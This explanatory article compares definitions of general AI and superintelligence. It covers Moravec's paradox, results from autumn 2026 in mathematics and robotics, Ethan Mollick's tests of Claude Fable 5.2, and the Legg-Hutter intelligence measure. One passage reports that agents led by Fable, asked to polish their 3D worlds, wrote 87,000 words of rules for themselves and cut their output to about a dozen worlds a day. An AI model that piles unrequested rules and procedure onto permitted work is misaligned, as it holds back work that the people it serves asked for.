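# General AI and superintelligence: how they differ, and why tasks easy for people can be hard for machines

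## General AI, superintelligence and Moravec's observation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that far exceeds human ability across virtually all of them. Definitions differ over which tasks count and whether the machine is compared with a typical adult, an expert, the best individual or a large organised group, so the same machine can qualify under one definition but not another.

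Machines are also good at some work that people find hard and bad at some things that a small child does without thinking. Researchers remarked on this in the 1980s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the observation its best-known form. It complicates talk of machines reaching "the human level", because a machine can pass that level on one task and remain far below it on another.

### Breadth and level

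How many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator does only arithmetic, but does it faster and more reliably than any person. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, plays far above any human champion but cannot play checkers. Engineers call a system that does one kind of task narrow AI, whatever its level of skill.

Early language models were nearly the opposite of calculators, which became superhuman at arithmetic decades ago but were not general. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text; current ones also handle images, write computer code and operate other programs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would attempt a translation, a summary, a poem or a sum, but a competent adult would have done most of them better. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses the calculator and the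 first large language models to show that breadth and level of ability vary independently. In these terms, AGI is broad and about as good as people, while ASI is at least as broad and far better. Many machines have already become superhuman without becoming general.

People disagree about whether a system that is broad but unskilled should be called AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models. Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet first and would learn better than people do from less reading. His objection is about how efficiently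 a system learns, which neither breadth nor level of skill measures.

A system's level of ability is also harder to describe when the system is broad. A calculator has a single level, while a system that does a thousand kinds of task has one for each, and these need not match. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when its abilities are far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. The average can then be "human-level" even if the system is nowhere near the human level on any single task.

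### Where the words came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the abbreviations. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition has no separate stage for general but ordinary ability, and it excludes a machine that surpasses people at all but one intellectual activity.

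In the same year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. The ability he described is closer to what people now call AGI, and his prediction did not come true.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its current sense. In a 1998 paper, he used it to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a wide readership.

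At first, only a small group of researchers used the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people picked it up. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a collection of essays about machines that could think across many domains, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the phrase. Goertzel edited the book with Cassio Pennachin, and it came out in 2007. The word "general" distinguished the machines the group hoped to build from the narrow systems most of the field was working on. That goal had been unfashionable in the lean years of the 1990s, when, Goertzel told Musser, people took anyone who talked about building thinking machines for "a nutcase".

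Goertzel and the other pioneers expected AGI to become ASI in time because they saw no reason for evolution to have stopped at the highest possible intelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. They still distinguished the two ideas, but Agüera y Arcas complains that people now often say AGI when they mean ASI, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new Astra model might mean AGI had arrived or was close, readers could interpret the claim in several different ways.

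### What Moravec observed

Early AI succeeded in logic, algebra, geometry and board games, which people need schooling or practice to learn. Vision and common sense turned out to be harder for machines. Many researchers had expected both to follow soon, because they assumed that the subjects people have to study were the hardest part.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox, although it contains no contradiction. It is surprising only to someone who expects the order of difficulty of tasks to be the same for machines as for people.

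Moravec compared two adult accomplishments with two areas of infant skill, and he was describing the computers of the 1980s. His claim does not imply that everything people find hard is easy for a machine, or that machines will never match a one-year-old's skills. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the idea much more strongly in 1994, writing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", and later discussions often treat Pinker's slogan as Moravec's claim.

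Other researchers had come to much the same view. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later remarked that the field had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and symbolic integration. It had left out what a child of four or five does all day, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room. Marvin Minsky, also at MIT, wrote in 1986 that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." If that is right, a researcher's own sense of effort is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement are very old skills that natural selection has had time to refine, while abstract reasoning is recent.

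### The contrast in autumn 2026

Machines have since gone a long way beyond checkers. Two mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 show how far.

The older puzzle behind the first is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical expression can be made true. The expression has $n$ variables, each either true or false, and is made up of clauses with at most three variables apiece. Trying every assignment takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Researchers had found methods that need only about $1.31^n$ steps, but that is roughly $2^{0.39n}$, so the exponent still grows in proportion to $n$. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some constant $c > 0$ for which no algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT within $2^{cn}$ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst case takes exponential time. Computer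 scientists had used it as an assumption in many proofs that other problems are hard.

It is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of $o(n)$, meaning that the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core of the method on 16 October 2026 with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

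OpenAI had reached the same conclusion independently. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced the company's refutation on 26 October, a day before Anthropic's paper appeared. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to interpret the results.

OpenAI's version of the algorithm does not make any real computation faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input of that size. The achievement is theoretical, so it belongs at the far end of the scale on which Moravec placed checkers.

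The second result is more famous. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the irregular spacing of the prime numbers to what is now called the Riemann zeta function, and conjectured that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one straight line in the complex plane. Mathematicians tried for more than 160 years to prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude".

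Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Checking the proof did not require anyone to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics, and then ran several independent proof checkers over the whole argument. No one has yet explained the proof's mathematical ideas in a way that people can follow.

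The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what machines can do alone than the Riemann proof, which Alpöge and Claude found together. The Riemann case better shows why a claim that machines cannot do something, including a household chore, needs a date. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), from 10 August, describes a failed attempt by Claude to prove the same hypothesis, although an unreleased research version did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie where Riemann expected them. Someone who wrote that summer that AI could not prove the Riemann hypothesis was right for about three months.

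On 25 November 2026, five days after Alpöge released the proof, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported that none of the language models tested had got a single item of laundry into a washing machine.

That trial was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another or with people. The robot was simulated, and each model controlled it through a harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Most robot builders instead use a robot policy, a trained program that turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into movements. Artificial Analysis let the models practise and then scored them in rooms they had not seen, so the trial also measured transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that a system has not trained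 on.

The comparison with mathematics is a little loose. An internal research model found the 3-SAT algorithm, while Artificial Analysis tested models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the proof and the laundry results may not have come from the same model. Both came from the same kind of model within the same two months.

This raises two questions. The first is whether a machine with human breadth would also come to beat people at every separate task. The second is whether the ease with which people do a task predicts how hard it will be for a machine. Moravec's examples suggest that the easier a task is for people, the harder it is for machines. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox has any such predictive power, and the robot trial gives some grounds for doubt. Walking and putting clothes in a washing machine are both easy for people, but in November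 2026 the models could do only the first, walking the robot to its goal in every navigation episode.

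## Where definitions draw the line between general AI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI and ASI differ in whom the machine has to match or beat, at which tasks, at how many of them, and by what margin. Few definitions specify all four.

### Definitions of AGI

The earliest definitions were loose on most of these points. Gubrud's 1997 definition covered systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Because it included systems that surpass the brain, it put AGI and ASI in one category. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition required a system to solve complex problems of many kinds, understand and control itself to a reasonable degree, and learn to solve problems that were new to it, with no comparison to people. A machine could meet this definition while doing most things worse than a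 ten-year-old, as long as it kept learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nursing, plumbing and driving are all economically valuable, so physical work counts. "Outperform" is a higher bar than "match". The charter does not specify which humans, though the natural comparison is with the people who already do each job. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, hours worked or wages. An economic definition is attractive because anyone can look for AGI's effects in the labour market. But employers also respond to prices, laws and customers' tastes, so a much cheaper machine may replace cashiers even if it does the job worse, and judges may keep their jobs even if a machine is better at judging.

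In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris replaced the single threshold with a series of performance levels and rated breadth separately. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults, an "Expert" system 90%, and a "Virtuoso" system 99%. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The bar for "skilled" is modest. For writing in English, for example, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in the language.

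A Competent AGI has to reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills. Physical abilities make a system more general, but it can qualify without them. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and the other chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level. They reserved the name "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a general system at the Superhuman level, so in their scheme AGI and ASI cover the same tasks and differ in how well the system performs them.

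*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) returns to a single threshold, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tries to make it measurable. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the larger claims for language models. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by working out which mental test scores rise and fall together. To measure these abilities, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and they made each ability worth 10% of the score. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

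GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for reading and writing, all ten for mathematics, and nine for general knowledge. It earned seven for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, six for hearing, and three for speed. It earned four each for working memory, vision, and accurate recall of stored knowledge. Neither model earned any points for storing new long-term memories. Both are now well behind the best models, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

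A high total score can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% while remembering nothing from the day before, which would make it useless in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore require 100% for AGI. They also leave out movement and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors", so a system with a perfect score could still be unable to pick up a sock.

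Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, also list ten abilities, but they do not add up the scores. The abilities include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), for which they found few good benchmarks. They propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to machines and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Each machine would get a profile of ten percentiles, one for each ability. If any percentile falls below the human median, they expect the machine to struggle with some things that most people can do.

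They do not name a percentile at which a system becomes an AGI. Fewer than half of adults are above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in $2^{10} = 1024$ would be, but the real share is larger because human abilities tend to go together. A machine at the median on every ability would perform more evenly than most of the people in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness (the software around the model), because people will use it that way. They concede that this makes a model's intelligence depend on that software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, but a harness that files notes and retrieves them could raise that score without any change to the model.

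Legg, who suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, has proposed the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. A system that cannot do some ordinary mental task that most people manage does not qualify, however good it is at proving theorems. Legg separates this from "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thinking, including what the most gifted scientists and artists do. He places ASI well beyond full AGI.

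### Definitions of ASI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes chess programs, and "greatly" excludes a machine that is only slightly better than people at everything. Bostrom allowed that a mind no better than a human one might qualify by running far faster, as might a very large number of ordinary minds working together.

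That last possibility complicates the comparison, because a company can run millions of copies of a single model, and it is not obvious whether to compare them with one person or with millions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring general AI against an individual and superintelligence against a large organisation. Genewein, Franklin and their colleagues, including Legg, work at Google DeepMind.

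Their AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since existing models already are.

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. Their benchmark for "superhuman" is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform these groups in a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of expert work, and the ASI would have at most one year to do better. The group is judged by the best result it could achieve,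 whether through its single best member or a team of the ideal size, so outperforming a badly run group would not be enough.

The definition includes a date because human ability changes over time. People with computers, search engines and better textbooks can do more than people without them, so a machine that outperformed every research field of 2010 might not outperform those of 2040. Without a date, in the extreme case, no machine could ever count as superintelligent, because a large enough group of people could respond to any problem by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 technology because ten years would not be enough to build an ASI starting from that technology.

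Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that needs no date. Their "human obsolescence" definition would count a system as an ASI if it did as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Chess has more or less reached this point, since a grandmaster who advises a strong program adds little. They think this definition sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people who have powerful AI to help them may go on contributing for a long time. They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even when people can add nothing to a machine's thinking, someone still has to use the machine to produce things that people want.

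Nobody can run the trial with 20,000 experts, so the closest evidence comes from problems that a whole field has already worked on for years. Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT is one example, but an ASI has to succeed on virtually all such problems.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI by reference to the median person and ASI by reference to 20,000 experts, which leaves a wide gap between the two. A machine that performed at expert level, but no better, in law, medicine, engineering and every other field would fall into this gap. No human has such broad expertise. They write that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't give it a name of its own. The gap isn't a problem for their definitions because they treat intelligence as a continuum, modeled on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks.

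| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | How many | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter: AGI | Humans, not specified | Economically valuable work | Most | Outperforms |
| *Levels of AGI*: Competent AGI | Skilled adults | Cognitive | Most | 50th percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | All | Matches |
| Legg: Minimal AGI | Typical people | Cognitive | All that people can typically do | Matches |
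| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | The median human | Cognitive | Most | Matches |
| *Levels of AGI*: ASI | Every individual | Cognitive | Most | Outperforms all |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | Humans | All domains of interest | Virtually all | Greatly exceeds |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of experts | All human interest and activity | Virtually all | Reliably better, ten times faster |

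### One system under four definitions

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording of a definition matters. Suppose a system's makers test it on six tasks, five mental and one physical, and compare it with adults in general and with people skilled at each task.

| Task | Share of all adults it outperforms | Share of skilled people it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 99% | 97% |
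| Writing a computer program | 99% | 92% |
| Drafting a contract | 98% | 65% |
| Diagnosing an illness from case notes | 95% | 35% |
| Running a small office for a month | 30% | 10% |
| Clearing a kitchen after a meal | 2% | 1% |

Genewein and colleagues would classify this system as an AGI. The kitchen task does not count because it is not cognitive, and the system is above the median adult on four of the remaining five. It cannot run an office as well as an ordinary person, but the definition requires success on only "most" cognitive tasks, so it allows a few failures of this kind.

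Hendrycks and colleagues test underlying abilities instead of jobs, and they require full marks in all ten domains. Suppose the system does badly in the office because it forgets by Thursday what someone told it on Monday. It would lose marks for long-term memory, so they would not call it an AGI. It would pass if they required full marks in only most of the domains.

*Levels of AGI* compares the system with skilled people, so the diagnosis task now counts as a failure, because the system is better at it than 95% of adults but only 35% of doctors. The system still reaches the 50th percentile on three of the five cognitive tasks, which makes it a Competent AGI. It is not an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on only two.

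Clearing a kitchen counts under OpenAI's charter because people are paid to do it. If all six tasks have equal weight and the system is compared with people who do them for a living, it outperforms them on three of the six, so it is not an AGI, because the charter requires most. Without the kitchen task, it would outperform them on three of five and would be an AGI. With unequal weights, the answer could change again, depending on whether programming or office work accounts for more of the economy.

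If the makers improved the system until every figure in the table was 100%, it would be an ASI under the 2023 ladder, because it would outperform every individual. The table would not be enough to classify it under the same company's 2026 definition, because percentiles compare the system only with individuals. A machine that narrowly beats the world's best mathematician may still do worse than an entire field of mathematicians working for ten years, so the table would also need to compare the system with groups.

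### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the release, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." A journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, which would once have had contractual consequences under an agreement with Microsoft. Brockman replied that such a declaration no longer had those consequences and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack. Brockman did not argue at the briefing that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter would require for AGI.

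Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, declaring within days that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and another 400,000 were on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Both men have a commercial interest, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to want a definition written by someone else.

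Neither man gave one. The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests go back to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In others, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, earn a university degree or hold down ordinary jobs.

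Astra had excellent results on some modern benchmarks, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It also did very well on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, whose makers warn that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But for the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities that researchers regard as part of general intelligence. The comparison therefore supports the claim that Astra is highly capable in the areas tested, but whether it is general has been only partly examined.

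The AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. If AGI means one system that can do most things, a company cannot reach it by adding up what several of its models do separately. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

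Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had drawn up as part of a bet. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film or learning a new video game in a few hours. Another is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Astra did with at least one important proof. But three of the ten call for a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel, and a machine would have to do at least one of these to pass. Hardly any human could pass, so the test sets a standard well above the median person, although Marcus and Brundage present it as a test for AGI.

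Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay about the language models of that time that AGI was already here, so the case does not depend on Astra. Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to an open-ended range of other tasks. This is false for people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave their mathematics, chess and music intact. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

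A comment in *Nature* in February 2026, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, reached the same conclusion by looking at how people apply the word "intelligence" to one another. A person doesn't have to be perfect or know every field to be considered generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues think it unfair to require more of a machine, and they argue that many objections to current systems hold them to a standard of superintelligence, rather than general intelligence, without saying so. The same criticism could be made of the three prize-winning tasks in Marcus and Brundage's list.

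A higher score on any of the tests would not answer Bach's objection, which is about how much a system has to read in order to learn. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that he misses a creative spark. Matching one of the founders of the field at greater speed would be more than enough if AGI only has to match the median human. The missing spark counts against Astra only if AGI also requires originality, as Goertzel argues it should.

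Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under definitions based only on task performance, but failed under those based on psychological test batteries or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions because evidence that machines had replaced workers was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't settle whether Astra is AGI. They do show that the choice of definition can matter more than the next benchmark result. Aguilera Briones also wants anyone who adopts a definition to examine who wrote it, who profits from it and who may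 certify that a system meets it.

### Jagged AGI

Unlike Brockman and Huang, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School chose a definition first. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This definition is stricter than that of Genewein and colleagues because it compares AI with experts rather than the median human. It is also narrower because, as Mollick acknowledges, it excludes the physical world, dealings with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is one duty among several.

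Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, and set it tasks from several fields. One was to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

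Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who judges business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would give customers too little for their money, so he tested only the planning of a company, not the running of it. He thinks AI probably could not yet run one consistently by itself.

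In the most revealing task, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941 as something enjoyable. The course was notoriously hard, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable researched it, wrote a piece on each of the 35 major works and used other agents to check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless course website with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the same poems. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but noticed none of them by itself. Mollick is not sure whether to blame the machine's judgement, a difference in taste or his own instructions.

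The last task was original research in entrepreneurship. Mollick's first impression was that the resulting paper exceeded what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the work "actually interesting and useful".

*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a separate project in which Mollick had Fable lead a team of agents in building 3D worlds. They made 328 in two days, of uneven quality and often on the same themes, so he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. Within days, output fell from hundreds of new worlds a day to about a dozen. Agents Mollick sent to investigate found that the team had built a bureaucracy to carry out the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

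Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Willison (2025) quotes him using the second phrase in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were superhuman at some things and so unreliable at others that it took human expertise to tell which was which. By November 2026, Mollick no longer saw simple errors as the main problem. The weaknesses were now in taste, judgement and knowing when to stop, which are harder to measure in percentiles.

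These tests record one person's impressions. Mollick chose the tasks and marked the results himself, knowing that a machine had done the work, and no human experts attempted the same tasks for comparison. Few people could repeat the exercise cheaply. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to try it. Still, the tasks were varied and new, and Mollick reported the failures in enough detail for a reader to disagree with his "almost".

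This disagreement has persuaded some people that the term AGI is worthless. Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term and reads Brockman's "spiritual concept" as an admission of that. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues instead that definitions blur as one gets near the goal, which does not mean they were meaningless before. Nobody needed to specify which humans, or how many tasks, to see that a program that could only play Go was not an AGI. Whether Astra and Fable 5.2 qualify does depend on whether the standard is most tasks or all of them, and whether the comparison is with the median adult or an expert. Those choices do not yet affect whether they count as superintelligence, because an ASI has to outperform people at virtually everything, and in November 2026 Fable still needed Mollick to tell it that its website was boring.

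## Theory: why general ability need not mean being best at everything

Mollick judged Fable 5.2 on a handful of tasks he had chosen, but a mathematical definition of intelligence can cover every task a computer could set. With such a definition, a few lines of arithmetic can show, without testing any real machine, that the more intelligent of two systems need not be better at every task.

### The Legg-Hutter score

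Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started from an informal definition. Intelligence, they wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a maze or a game of chess, together with a rule for handing out rewards. Legg and Hutter's score for an agent $\pi$ is

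$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score. The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ in $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

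There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence involves making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

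Suppose that only three environments exist and that two agents, A and B, can expect these rewards in them:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Their scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{8}(1) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0) = 0.375$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{32}(1) \approx 0.294$$

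Agent A is more intelligent by this measure even though it gets no reward in environment 3, where B performs perfectly, so a higher average does not require being better at every task. Environment 3 has less than 8% of the total weight, so B's success there cannot make up for its losses in the two simpler environments.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If all three environments counted equally, B would win with an average of 0.8 to A's 0.67. Even within Legg and Hutter's scheme, the weights depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In another language, environment 3 might take 2 bits to describe, and the other two might take 3 and 5. A would then score 0.156 and B 0.359. Legg and Hutter expect switching between simple languages to make little difference to comparisons of highly intelligent machines, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant solution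 to the problem.

Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its score is very low because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed would lose to Deep Blue at chess but score higher, because it could pick up simple patterns in a great many environments.

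Nobody can compute the exact universal intelligence score of a person or a language model, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in all cases. A program can only approach the score in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains. Legg and Hutter did not know whether people would score well. They expected a person to manage the very simple environments but thought that a brain built largely to process signals from human senses might score no better overall than some learning programs.

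### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised before he and Legg defined the measure. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. It then calculates the expected long-run reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest. No computer could run AIXI, because it needs the uncomputable $K$ and would have to evaluate an impossibly large number of futures.

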